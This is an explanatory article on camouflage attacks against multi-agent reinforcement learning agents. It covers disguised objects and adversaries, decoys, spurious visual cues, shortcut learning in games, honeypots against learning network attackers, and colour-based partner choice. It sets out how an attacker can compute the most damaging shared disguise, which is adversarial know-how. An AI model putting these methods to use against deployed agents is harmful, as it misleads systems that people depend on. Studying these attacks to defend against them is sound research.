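# Camouflage and deceptive visual cues as an attack on learning agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

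## What a camouflage attack changes and what it leaves alone

A camouflage attack aims to deceive machines that learn by trial and error. The attacker changes the appearance of an object, or of itself, without changing anything else about it. Every learner that observes the object sees the same false appearance and acts on it. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed this form of the attack in *Camouflage Adversarial Attacks on Multiple Agent Systems*, a short paper for the International Symposium on Information Theory (ISIT).

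Ziqing Lu, Guanlin Liu, Lifeng Lai and Weiyu Xu, who wrote the ISIT paper, work at the University of Iowa and the University of California, Davis. Their earlier paper, *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* (November 2023), is about an attacker with a limited budget who falsifies what each agent perceives. Their later and longer article, *Camouflage Adversarial Attacks on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, adds attacks on agents that are still learning. IEEE Transactions on Signal Processing published it online in December 2025 and in its 2026 volume.

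### A game on nine squares

The attack targets reinforcement learners, which are programs that act, receive a numerical reward for what follows, and adjust their behaviour to collect more of it. In one of the games that Lu and colleagues use, three victims move around a three-by-three board, one square up, down, left or right at a time. Two attackers stand still, one in the centre and one in the middle of the bottom row. A victim receives 10 points for stepping onto the middle square of the top row, 1 point for a square with an attacker on it, and 5 points for any other square.

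Each moving piece is an *agent*, a program that chooses actions. The *state* is the situation the game is really in, here the positions of all the pieces. An *observation* is whatever information about the state reaches an agent, and it may be incomplete or wrong. The points are the *reward*. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the *value* of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there onwards if it follows its policy:

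V(s) = E[ R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T ], starting in state s and following π for T steps.

Suppose an agent is on the left-hand square of the middle row, with two moves left. It collects 5 + 10 = 15 if it moves up and then right, but only 1 + 10 = 11 if it moves to the centre and then up. No route gives more than 15, so 15 is the value of that state under the best policy. The agent learns that attackers are bad for it without being told, because over many rounds it gets low rewards on the squares where they stand.

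In a *Markov decision process*, the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. A *Markov game* has several agents, and the next state and the rewards can depend on what all of them do together. In the manuscript of the longer article, Lu and colleagues simplify the main camouflage model by assuming that each agent's action affects only its own state, so the agents are linked through the set of objects they all look at. They add one two-player game in which joint moves matter.

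The camouflage studies list every state of a nine-square board and calculate the best policy exactly. That isn't feasible for a robot with a camera, so *deep reinforcement learning* uses a neural network to choose an action from each observation. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on multi-agent learners by Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), explains that changes too slight for a person to notice can greatly alter a network's output. The board results are therefore evidence of how much a disguise can harm an agent that plays perfectly on what it observes, but not of how easily a trained network mistakes one object for another.

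### True status, appearance and observation

Lu and colleagues describe the deception with three quantities and two functions. An object has a true status X. It shows an appearance Y. The camouflage function g turns the one into the other, and the observation function hᵢ turns the appearance into what agent i perceives:

Y = g(X), and agent i observes hᵢ(Y) = hᵢ(g(X)).

Without camouflage, Y = X. The function hᵢ can include noise, so that an agent sometimes misreads even an honest object.

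Suppose the attacker is at position X, in the centre of the board, and g makes it appear at Y, in the top left corner. (The board and the payments come from the paper, but this disguise is only an illustration.) Then hᵢ(Y) is agent i's reading of where the attacker stands. That reading puts the agent in an *apparent state*, the situation it takes itself to be in, as distinct from the *true state*. The paper calls the apparent state "delusional" and the victims "recipients".

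In each time step, the attackers first set the appearances. Each agent then applies its policy to the apparent state, but the true state determines the rewards and what happens next. All the damage comes from this mismatch. The agent on the left-hand square now observes an attacker in the corner and an empty centre. The route through the corner appears to be worth 11 and the route through the centre 15, so the agent goes through the centre and receives 11. Its policy is no worse than before, because it still picks the best route for the board the agent observes.

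The assumptions favour the attackers, who know every victim's policy in advance and choose the appearances that minimise the victims' total expected reward. The victims do not know they are under attack, so they have no reason to doubt an appearance or use a move to check it. These are reasonable starting assumptions for a worst-case study, but the resulting figures are not forecasts of what a real opponent with partial knowledge would achieve.

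### One disguise for every observer

In the formula, hᵢ is indexed by agent and g is not, because all the agents look at the same appearance. Victims with identical sensors and the same view make identical errors. If they look from different angles or through different noise, their errors differ in detail but remain correlated. The shared appearance distinguishes a camouflage attack from a *per-agent perception attack* (the authors' term is "state perception attack"), which alters each agent's observations separately and can give each of them a different false picture.

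A second agent, on the right-hand square of the middle row, shows how a shared disguise limits the attacker. This agent's honest choice, going up to the top right corner and then left, is also worth 15. When the central attacker is disguised as standing in the top left corner, both the centre and the top right corner look free to this agent. The two routes look equally good, so it might take either one, although the same disguise is certain to mislead its teammate. A per-agent attacker would show the left-hand agent an attacker in the top left corner and the right-hand agent an attacker in the top right corner, and both agents would walk through the centre.

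However, the constraint does not always hinder the attacker. If the second of the two attackers on the board, the one in the bottom row, is also disguised and appears in the top right corner, both agents see both corners blocked and the centre open, and this shared picture misleads them equally. Much therefore depends on how many objects the attacker can disguise and whether the victims can be misled by the same false picture.

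Given the same set of possible false pictures, camouflage can never do more harm than a per-agent attack, because a per-agent attacker can also show every victim the same picture. In the small games of Lu and colleagues, the difference in harm ranged from zero to about 22 per cent of the victims' normal reward.

Shared error also produces a different kind of failure from errors that differ between agents. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) designed a per-agent attack to make teammates disagree. They train a network to predict each agent's observation from the observations of the others, then search for small changes that make the prediction fail. In their example, two agents must intercept a moving target together but cannot, because each perceives it in a different place. Under camouflage, the two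 agents would coordinate without difficulty but arrive together at the wrong place. The paper's experiments cover 22 tasks and use deep networks, so they provide a different kind of evidence from the exact calculations on the board.

In *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, a position paper on teams of drones and other uncrewed aircraft, Imani and Lan (2026) point out that much of the confidence in decentralised teams rests on the assumption that errors are weakly correlated and tend to average out. They are mainly concerned with teammates whose beliefs drift apart. Camouflage defeats the averaging differently, by leading teammates into the same error. Ten agents that view the same painted object with the same kind of camera do not judge it independently, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

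### Neighbouring attacks

Other attacks interfere at different points in the loop between agent and environment. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) studies an attacker who modifies rewards before the agents receive them (reward poisoning) or actions before the environment receives them (action poisoning). Researchers are also still studying attacks on individual agents' perception. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the attacker first picks a harmful action for each compromised agent, then separately computes the small change to each agent's observation that brings its policy closest to that action.

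| Attack | What the attacker must control | What changes | Do the victims' errors agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage | The look of an object, or its own look | The appearance that all victims observe | Yes: identical or correlated |
| Per-agent perception attack | The observations of each victim | Each victim's picture, separately | Only if the attacker wants them to |
| Reward poisoning | The rewards on their way to the learners | The payment each learner records | Not necessarily |
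| Action poisoning | The actions on their way to the environment | The move that the environment carries out | The victims need not misperceive anything |

The claim that camouflage is the more practical attack rests on the column on control. An attacker who owns a vehicle can repaint it without touching anybody's sensors. Per-agent attacks require more access. Andam and colleagues compare theirs to intercepting transmitted data, or to feeding false signals to a satellite-navigation receiver or a laser scanner. This argument about access is plausible, but Lu and colleagues, who call the per-agent attack "likely more difficult", do not measure what either attack would cost to carry out against real machines. The cost of camouflage also varies, since painting a vehicle is much cheaper than building an aircraft that radar cannot detect.

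Camouflage is closely related to known attacks on machine learning systems. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (ACM Computing Surveys, 2025), Standen and colleagues derive five routes of attack from 57 papers on attacks and defences. An adversary can perturb actions, observations or the messages between agents, send malicious messages of its own, or use legal moves to steer the game into situations that the victims handle badly. According to the survey, perturbing observations requires the adversary either to alter the environment or to gain access to the sensors. Camouflage alters the environment. Among attacks of this kind, its closest relative is the *adversarial patch*, a printed or painted pattern computed to make a vision network misclassify or misinterpret an image. One attack in the survey worked similarly, by controlling the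 appearance of a square object within a learning agent's view.

Changing an object's appearance to fool a reinforcement learning agent was not new in 2024. Lu and colleagues added a group of victim agents that all see the same disguise, and a method for calculating the most damaging one. Their conference abstract describes camouflage as a "brand-new form of attack", but the abstract of the published article uses the narrower and better description "a new form of perception attack".

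### Decoys and disguised adversaries

Lu and colleagues give two quite different examples of camouflage. One is an unimportant object made to look like a valuable target so that enemy robots waste resources attacking it. The other is an aircraft in flight that appears absent because ordinary radar cannot detect it.

The fake target is a *decoy*, an object that looks valuable or harmless but gives a poor reward. Its true status X is "worth little" and its appearance Y is "worth a lot". A decoy harms victims without having to act, because they waste resources on it. A victim that reaches one at least receives the poor reward, which a learner still in training can use to revise its estimate of the decoy's value.

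A *disguised adversary* is a hostile agent that looks like an ordinary or cooperative one. The aircraft is an extreme case because it appears not to be there at all. Unlike a decoy, a disguised adversary has its own policy, so it can choose when to act and adapt to what the victims do. If many players look alike, the victims may be unable to tell which one caused a loss. Research mostly classifies hostile players by what they do rather than by whether they look hostile. Standen and colleagues put them under legal moves that exploit an opponent's weaknesses, while *SAJA* (2025), a study of combined attacks, counts inserting adversarial agents as a form of action attack.

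The board game combines the two forms. When the attacker in the centre appears to be in the corner, its real position is hidden, and the centre square becomes a decoy because it looks harmless and gives a reward of 1.

### Before and after learning

Everything described so far on the board is a *test-time attack*. The agents have finished learning without an attacker, their policies are fixed, and the attacker falsifies only the inputs to those policies. If the attacker stops, the agents immediately play as well as they did before.

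In a *training-time attack*, the disguise is present while the agents learn, so they learn the wrong policy. The environment gives rewards based on the true state, but the agent attributes them to the apparent state. In the version that Lu and colleagues analyse, the attackers then withdraw, and the victims play the real game with the policy they learned under the disguise. This kind of attack may be harder to arrange. Andam and colleagues note that interfering with training is not always feasible, and they regard deployed systems as arguably more exposed.

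Suppose that throughout training, the attacker in the centre appears to be in the top left corner. The agent receives a reward of 5 for stepping onto the corner, where it sees an attacker, and 1 for stepping onto the centre, which looks empty. If it generalises from these rewards, it learns to prefer squares that show an attacker to squares that look empty. When the camouflage is removed, the agent sees the attacker in the centre and walks towards it.

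## How objects that look valuable mislead a learner

A reinforcement learner attaches value to whatever visible features accompanied reward during training, so it can link reward to the wrong appearance even when nobody interferes with that training. An attacker can later put those features on a worthless object.

False colours can also mislead a machine that does not learn. In *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability*, Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen (2025) calculated which beacon colours a defender should swap, within a limited budget, to maximise the chance that a robot navigating by those colours ends up at a decoy goal. The robot's designers had fixed its response to each colour, whereas a reinforcement learner has to work out how to respond from its rewards, which often fit several answers.

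### How value attaches to a colour

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, not an experiment. An agent collects coins and describes every object it sees with two numbers, one for colour and one for shape. A genuine coin has colour 3 and shape 1, and it pays 10 points. The agent estimates what an object is worth by giving each feature a weight:

estimated value = w₁ × colour + w₂ × shape.

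This makes it a *linear value learner*. Both weights start at zero, so at first it values every object at nothing. After each coin it takes the error, which is the payment minus the estimate, and corrects the weights by *gradient descent*, a method that changes them in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest:

new weight = old weight + step size × error × feature.

Suppose the step size is 0.05. The first coin produces an error of 10, so the colour weight rises by 0.05 × 10 × 3 = 1.5 and the shape weight by 0.05 × 10 × 1 = 0.5. The agent now values a coin at 5. The second coin therefore produces an error of 5 and moves the weights to 2.25 and 0.75. The error halves with every coin, and the weights approach (3, 1), which give a coin a value of 9 + 1 = 10.

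Colour now accounts for nine of the ten points, only because the number for colour is larger. The weights (0, 10), which ignore colour, would predict the payments equally well. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) restates the general result that when many sets of weights fit the data, gradient descent from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squares. That sum is 10 for (3, 1) and 100 for (0, 10), so gradient descent finds (3, 1).

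An attacker now places a disc with a coin's colour but not its shape, so its features are 3 and 0. The agent values it at 9. If the disc's true reward is −10, the estimate is off by 19. The agent had only seen the colour and shape together, so it could not tell from its rewards which of them mattered. Colour was a *spurious cue*, a visible feature that accompanied reward during training but did not cause it.

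If the agent meets such decoys while it is still learning, it can correct the mistake. The weights then have to satisfy two conditions:

3w₁ + w₂ = 10 for the coin, and 3w₁ = −10 for the decoy.

The only solution is (−3.33, 20). With these weights the agent values the coin at 10 and the decoy at −10, and the error disappears.

The correction takes much longer than the original learning, however. At the same step size, four coins were enough to bring the first estimate within a point of the truth. If the agent now meets decoys and coins in turn, it needs about 80 of each to get both estimates that close. The first decoy cuts the estimate for a coin from 10 to 1.45, because the two objects share a colour. The second decoy pushes the estimate for decoys below zero, but the next coin lifts it above zero again, and this continues until the ninth pair. An agent that chooses its own targets may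 take longer still, because it avoids decoys while their estimated value is negative and so collects no further evidence about them.

None of this helps if the decoy also copies the shape. The conditions become 3w₁ + w₂ = 10 and 3w₁ + w₂ = −10, and no weights satisfy both. A neural network has the same problem, since identical inputs give identical outputs. The estimate settles at an average of the two rewards, weighted by how often each object appears. In the notation of Lu and colleagues, two different true statuses X produce the same appearance Y. To tell the objects apart, the agent needs more information, for example from the object's position or a closer look.

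Training on varied appearances can teach an agent to distinguish a valuable object from a decoy that copies only its colour. This does not work when the decoy copies everything the agent observes, so perfect copies need a different remedy.

### Useful and decorative features

Song and colleagues studied spurious cues in single agents, most of them neural networks, with no attacker present. The problem they describe is visual. They split an observation into two parts:

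observation = h( f(s), g_θ(s) ).

The function f extracts the features of the state s that have the same meaning in every level of a game, such as the player's figure, the monsters and the items. The function g_θ, which is unrelated to the camouflage function g, produces decoration that varies with the level θ, such as textures and backgrounds. The function h combines the two into one picture. *Observational overfitting* occurs when an agent relies on decoration that happens to correlate with reward in its training levels. Song and colleagues measure the effect as a *generalisation gap*, which is the average reward on the training levels minus the average reward over all levels.

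Their motivating case is the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, in which the agent earns reward by moving right. They trained agents on 47 levels and tested them on 11 new ones. Maps of the parts of the picture that most affected the agent's choices highlighted the timer in the corner and the clouds in the background, both of which change steadily as the player advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the full training score of 5,000. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for a small network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a more elaborate one. These gains of 8 to 11 per cent are modest, but two to three times the standard deviation of 40 between runs.

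Song and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a linear control problem. The agent observes the same underlying state twice, once through 100 numbers with a fixed meaning and once through 1,000 numbers whose meaning changes from level to level. On a single training level it can perform equally well using either set or any mixture of the two, much as it could with colour and shape. For a simplified one-step version, they prove that gradient descent from random starting weights cannot remove the agent's reliance on the changing numbers. In their simulations, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of how many changing numbers there were.

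In tests by Song and colleagues, larger image networks picked up fewer of these cues than smaller ones. The three networks saw only decoration, so an agent could succeed only by memorising each level. The smallest network memorised 30 levels but not 50, the middle one memorised two but not five, and the largest could not memorise even two. The researchers suggest that extra layers push learning towards simpler solutions. If so, a network's size is a poor guide to how easily decoration misleads it.

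The widest gaps appeared in CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. After training on 100 levels, 16 network designs scored 9 or 10 points on those levels but 2.5 to 6.5 on new ones. Not all of that loss comes from decoration, since new CoinRun levels also differ in layout. The changes were also random, whereas an attacker who controls the decoration can choose the version that does the most harm.

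### Cues that a policy creates for itself

The timer in *Sonic* is a spurious cue built into the game. A policy can also produce spurious cues, as Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) showed in *Bad Habits*. They call this effect *policy confounding*, and it can occur with a single agent and no attacker.

In the main example, an agent starts at the left end of a maze, where it sees a green or purple signal that is visible only there. It must then go to the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is 1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. At first the agent has to remember the signal. Once it has settled on the shortest routes, it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple. From then on its position reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal without losing reward.

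Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one path to the other. An agent that remembered the signal could still choose the right goal, but the trained agents relied on their position and no longer could.

The formal definition compares two averages. Let Φ(s) be the part of the situation that the agent still takes into account. Policy confounding is present if, for some situation and action a,

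R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same inequality holds for the predicted next situation. On the left is the reward that follows when the policy π itself has brought the agent there. On the right is the reward when something else may have put it there, which is what "do" stands for. At the green goal, the left side is always +1, because the policy goes there only after a green signal. The right side can be +1 or −1.

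The result depended heavily on the algorithm. Agents trained with PPO, which learns only from the current policy's recent experience, first improved in the altered maze and then got worse as they committed to one route. Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from a store of older experience, continued to perform perfectly when the store held 100,000 steps. When it held only 10,000, it filled with near-identical runs and performance in the altered maze fell. Replacing a fifth of the PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze, but random actions were not enough in another maze, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door.

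Suau and colleagues used three small grid worlds and leave open how often this happens in realistic settings, but the mechanism is directly relevant to decoys. Early in training, an agent wanders into decoys, so it has reason to check a coin's shape. If its final route passes only genuine coins, checking the shape no longer increases its reward, and a network may stop doing so. An attacker who then places a decoy on that route could fool an agent that would have recognised it earlier in training.

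### Atari agents on altered games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tested for such shortcuts across many games and with newer algorithms. They built HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 altered versions of Atari games. Because the games' source code is not public, they alter the games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play.

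Most of the alterations make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a road, the cars stand still. In *Kangaroo*, the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player are gone. In *Space Invaders*, the protective shields move one or three pixels to the right, and in other games only the colours change. The reasoning is that added difficulty cannot explain an agent's failure at an easier game, so the failure suggests that the agent never learned the game in the intended way.

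*Pong* is the clearest example. The computer-controlled opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Trained agents use the opponent's paddle to position their own. Their performance drops when researchers hide the opponent or change how it moves, even though the ball is as visible as before. Researchers found this shortcut only by changing the game, because maps of what influences the network had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made the agent appear to be following the ball.

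Delfosse and colleagues tested agents from six standard algorithms, each trained on 200 million frames of the original game. The main comparison covered 15 games with one alteration each. The most robust algorithm, IMPALA, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of them, and the others generally lost more. About 130 people also practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and altered versions for 15 minutes each. They did better on the altered version in 13 games, slightly worse in *Bank Heist*, where the alteration adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where it changes the maze.

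The team also tried agents that receive a representation of the objects on the screen instead of the full picture. Colour changes hardly affected them, but most still failed when objects behaved differently. The best of these agents, which choose actions with decision trees, lost about 20 per cent overall. Discarding colour therefore protects against false colours, but not against other cues that coincided with reward.

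The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the agents. The human players were beginners who may still have been improving when they reached the altered version, while the agents had finished training and already scored highly, so their scores had further to fall. Many of the alterations change how a game works rather than how it looks. Each agent was the only learner in its game, and no attacker searched for the most harmful change. The colour changes and the *Pong* result are the most relevant to camouflage. The *Pong* agent relied on a cue that the other player controls, and an opponent that could move freely could exploit that.

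### Rewards that mislead without a disguise

An agent can also go wrong when every object looks like what it is. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) tested learners on *deceptive games*, which they define as games whose reward structure leads away from the best policy. Their definition excludes false information, so the deception is not visual. Each game also has only one agent.

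They trained agents with A2C, a common deep reinforcement learning method, for five million frames per game. For comparison, they ran six planning algorithms, which can simulate the results of moves before acting but have only 40 milliseconds to choose each one. Every algorithm played each game about 150 times.

| Game | The trap | Average score of A2C | Best planner | Worst planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
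| DeceptiCoins, level 1 | Taking the nearest coins closes off the path to more coins | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| DeceptiCoins, level 2 | The same, on a larger board | 3.79 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| DeceptiCoins, level 3 | The same, on the largest board | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.23 |
| WaferThinMints | Nine mints are good, and the tenth is fatal | −6.21 | 8.75 | −5.15 |
| Flower | Flowers are worth more if the agent lets them grow | 228.86 | 604.99 | 6.83 |
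| Invest | The agent must give up points to earn more later | 69.6 | 190.12 | 1.0 |

In DeceptiCoins, A2C found the better path on the two small boards but took the nearby coins on the largest. It could have discovered the better path there only by passing up a reward it had already found for long enough to reach a larger one.

WaferThinMints comes closest to the coin example. Each of the first nine mints earns a point, but the tenth, which looks the same, kills the player and subtracts 20 points. The only visible warning is a bar on the player's figure that shows how full the player is. A learner that values mints by appearance alone is therefore bound to be wrong at some point. A2C did worse here than all six planners, but it had not finished learning when training stopped, so too little training may explain part of its low score.

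In Flower, the agent's score fell as it learned to collect flowers more efficiently. A flower starts out worth nothing and grows to be worth 10 points. Early in training, the agent took so long to reach the flowers that they had time to grow. As it learned an efficient circuit, it picked them earlier, when they were worth less.

The "superstition" of the title appeared in Invest. Three bankers take points from the player and return more after a delay. The green one turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps, and the red one turns 7 into 15 after 60. In all five training runs the agent ended up dealing only with the green banker, although the red one offers the better deal. After each investment it walked to a distant corner, waited for the payout and walked back, which delayed the next investment. Walking to the corner took about as long as the payout did, so arriving there coincided with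 reward. The agent's own habit made the corner a spurious cue, like the position in the maze of Suau and colleagues.

The planners also fell into traps, though not always the same ones as the learner. Bontrager and colleagues say the two are not directly comparable, because the planners have a working model of the game and the learner does not. The games do show that careful observation has limits, because an agent can identify every coin, mint and banker correctly and still adopt a bad policy.

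### Fake exits and an opponent that learns

In the experiments so far, nobody adjusts the trap to the learner. In *Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings*, Mareddy and Maity (2025) trained two agents against each other with DQN. A robber crosses a grid towards one of several exits. At every step, a police agent sends one unit of reinforcements to an exit without knowing which one the robber has chosen. The robber's goal is to have as few units as possible at its chosen exit when it arrives.

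The fake exits are decoys for the police units, and the robber misleads the police by walking towards the wrong exit first. The experiment is therefore multi-agent, but the deception comes from the robber's movement rather than from disguised exits or a trap built into the reward structure.

The way the police agent earns reward affects what it can learn. If a step brings the robber closer to exit j and to no other exit, the police agent receives

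reward = β(2aⱼ − 1),

where aⱼ is the share of reinforcements it sends to exit j and β is a positive constant. It gains β for sending the unit to that exit and loses β for sending it elsewhere. Other rules cover steps that bring the robber closer to several exits, and a bonus rewards the agent for ignoring exits that the robber has already visited. No part of this reward depends on which exit is the true one. The designers have in effect attached value to the robber's direction of movement, and this is exactly the cue that the robber can falsify.

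On a seven-by-seven grid with one true and one fake exit, the trained police agent sent 28.57 per cent of its units to the fake exit when it faced the trained robber. Random assignment would have sent 50 per cent there. The police agent sent the same share to the fake exit against a robber that simply took the shortest path, so learning to deceive gave the robber no measurable advantage in this setting. With three fake exits, the trained police agent sent 44.44 per cent of its units to them against the trained robber, compared with an expected 75 per cent for random assignment. When the exit positions changed from game to game, it sent 40.34 per cent to fake exits.

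Mareddy and Maity also removed parts of their method one at a time. The full version wasted 28.6 per cent of the units, and a version without the special rewards wasted 46.6 per cent. Training only on fixed layouts gave the worst result, at 53.6 per cent, which fits the finding of Song and colleagues that agents pick up features peculiar to their training levels. The exact percentages need caution because, by the researchers' own definitions, the wasted share and the share that went to the true exit should add up to 100. For the full version, the true exit's share was 78 per cent, which brings the total to 106.6, and the other versions show similar excesses. The ranking of the versions is the same on both measures and is probably more reliable than the percentages.

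### Decoys in a computer network

Defenders of computer networks use decoys to mislead attackers. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley, 2021) adds decoys to a Microsoft simulator in which an attacking program learns to take over a network of nine machines. The two main kinds of decoy are fake machines copied from real ones. A network decoy refuses every connection, while a *honeypot* lets the attacker in but holds only false passwords and links that lead nowhere.

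The attacker receives 1,000 points for gaining control of a real machine and loses 100 the first time it connects to a fake one. It also loses 10 points for using a false password from a honeypot and 1 for repeating a mistake. In terms of the coin example, the fake machines match real ones in both colour and shape, although the attacker chooses from machines it has discovered in a simulated network rather than looking at pictures. The attacker is the only learning agent, since no active defender responds to it.

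With the fakes placed early on the attacker's route, Walter and colleagues report how often each attacker took over the whole network:

| Attacker | Wins with decoys | Wins with honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning (a neural network) | 58.64% | 18.68% |
| Q-learning with a table of values | 65.04% | 27.36% |
| Fixed rule: use any password found | 0% | 0% |
| Random valid actions | 59.08% | 18.92% |

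Honeypots did more harm than decoys to every attacker that ever won, because an intruder can waste many more moves inside a honeypot. Fakes near the start of the route also worked better than fakes near the end. The rule-based attacker never won, because it tried every password it found and many were false.

However, the random attacker did as well as the neural network. It has no learned values for a fake machine to mislead, so the fakes must have stopped it by adding dead ends. The experiment therefore supports using decoys as obstacles, but it does not show that they exploited the learning attackers' learned values. The penalties are also a modelling choice. They let the learner detect a fake as soon as it touches one, whereas a real intruder may set off a silent alarm and learn nothing from it.

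Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, trained the defender instead of the attacker. Their defender learns when to place decoys that the attacker cannot tell from real machines, but the attacker follows a scripted sequence of steps. Neither experiment therefore shows what happens when a defender learns to place decoys while the attacker learns to avoid them.

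## Choosing partners by colour

A learner that needs a partner can attach value to a player's colour, just as the coin collector attached it to a coin's. *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, a 2021 paper from DeepMind, demonstrated this. Economists use *statistical discrimination* to mean judging people by a visible trait that, in the chooser's experience, goes with a quality the chooser cannot yet observe. It does not require liking or disliking the group itself. The agents were deep networks, and nobody tried to deceive them. They could watch how every other player behaved, yet they defaulted to colour, the kind of feature that a hostile player could copy.

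### Six players and three boats

*Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Comanescu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by mostly the same researchers, describes the game in detail. Six players race back and forth across a river, usually eight times, to reach apples that give them reward. A boat needs two rowers, so every player has to find a partner before each race. The players walk around on the bank while barriers block the boats, then pair off when the barriers lift. Once two players are at a boat, nobody else can force their way in.

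A rower can either paddle or flail. Paddling moves the boat quickly if both partners do it, but a player who paddles alone is penalised. Flailing is slow but safe, whatever the partner does. In the version of the game in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a public collection of test environments for multi-agent learners, two paddlers move the boat one place every three time steps, and a player who paddles while the other flails loses half a point.

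Game theorists call this kind of problem a *stag hunt*. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can settle for a hare alone. Neither gains by betraying a willing partner, so the risk is choosing a partner who won't hunt the stag.

Every player has two visible marks, a colour and a badge. The colour, purple or teal, is easy to see but shared with other players. The badge, a pattern of two by two pixels in dark grey and white, is unique to the player for one *episode*, which is a full series of races. The game assigns new badges at the start of each episode, so players can learn nothing from another player's badge until they have watched that player row.

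An agent can tell how other players row by watching them, because the two rowing styles look different. According to *Melting Pot 2.0*, a boat with two paddlers advances in a steady rhythm, while flailing produces irregular progress and always leaves an oar in the air. The best policy is to choose a partner by colour in the first race, when no better information exists, and to watch all three boats during it. The agent should then remember the badges of the players who paddled and choose partners from among those players in the remaining races.

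### Training in biased communities

The DeepMind team trained one learner at a time among *bots*, players with fixed behaviour. Each training community had 20 bots, half of which always paddled and half of which always flailed. A number n from 0 to 10 set the colour bias, which is how closely colour goes with rowing style. A player's colour predicts its rowing almost perfectly in a strongly biased community and not at all in an unbiased one.

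The researchers trained agents with two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A3C and V-MPO, each with and without a memory component that carries information from one time step to the next. They then stopped learning and tested the agents for 50 episodes in unbiased communities. An agent that still chose partners by colour there was acting on a spurious cue from its training.

A *discrimination index* measures how strongly it did so. The idea is to count how often the agent shared a boat with each of four kinds of partner (purple paddlers, purple flailers, teal paddlers and teal flailers) and to compare two sums. In the 2025 version, which uses shares of all choices,

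behaviour difference = |purple paddlers − purple flailers| + |teal paddlers − teal flailers|,

colour difference = |purple paddlers − teal paddlers| + |purple flailers − teal flailers|,

and the index is the behaviour difference minus the colour difference. Suppose an agent spends 40 per cent of its races with purple paddlers, 40 per cent with purple flailers and 10 per cent with each kind of teal player. Its behaviour difference is 0 and its colour difference is 0.6, so its index is −0.6. The index of 2021 has the opposite sign and does not use shares. Its positive values mean choice by colour, and its figures are not comparable with those of 2025.

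An index value near zero does not prove that an agent ignores colour. An agent that rows only with purple paddlers turns away every teal paddler, yet it scores zero because the two differences cancel out.

### Colour with and without memory

The 2021 experiment gave these values, where a higher number means more choice by colour:

| Agent | Races per episode | Index in the first race | Index in the last race |
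|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| With memory | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Some reliance on colour is reasonable in the first race, since the agent has no other information. It is harder to justify in the last race, because by then the agent has had seven races to observe the others. Agents with memory relied on colour somewhat less in the last race than in the first, while agents without memory relied on it more. No agent ignored colour completely.

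In episodes of only two races, the index started at about 18 whether or not the agent had memory. An agent can use what it learns about individuals only once in so short an episode, which may be why these agents relied so heavily on colour.

Reliance on colour also grew roughly in proportion to the bias in training. A perfectly rational agent would always prefer purple partners in the first race if they were even slightly more likely to paddle, so a small bias would have the same effect as a large one. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, who found the same proportional pattern in 2025, suggest that the agents hedge, because each episode contains only five randomly drawn partners and a weak cue is often wrong in so small a group. Even partly reducing the bias in training therefore helps a defender, because it makes a colour less useful as a disguise.

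### Why the agents did not learn to watch

The 2025 experiment trained each agent for a billion time steps and tested it in 600 episodes. The agents again chose partners by colour, through to the last race, and memory helped only a little. In the test, agents trained where colour perfectly predicted rowing came close to the theoretical limit for choosing by colour. They could evidently get the partners they wanted, so clumsiness at the boats does not explain the result.

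Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the better policy is hard to discover because the agent has to follow three boats at once and connect what it sees to tiny badges. Second, choosing by colour reinforces itself. If an agent prefers purple players, it rows mostly with them, which confirms the preference. When it tries a teal partner, it earns less on average, which discourages further trials. The coin collector that avoids decoys is stuck in the same way.

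The researchers also built a mathematical model of repeated partner choice. *Stickiness* is the probability that an agent keeps a partner who has just paddled. *Awareness* is the probability that, when it needs a new partner, it picks a paddler because it has observed the other boats. If both fail, the agent falls back on colour. With γ for the chance of rowing with a paddler in one race and γ₁ for that chance in the first race, the model gives

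next γ = 1 − (1 − stickiness × γ) × (1 − awareness) × (1 − γ₁).

The agent ends up with a flailer only if it fails to keep a good partner, fails to spot another one, and then draws a flailer by colour.

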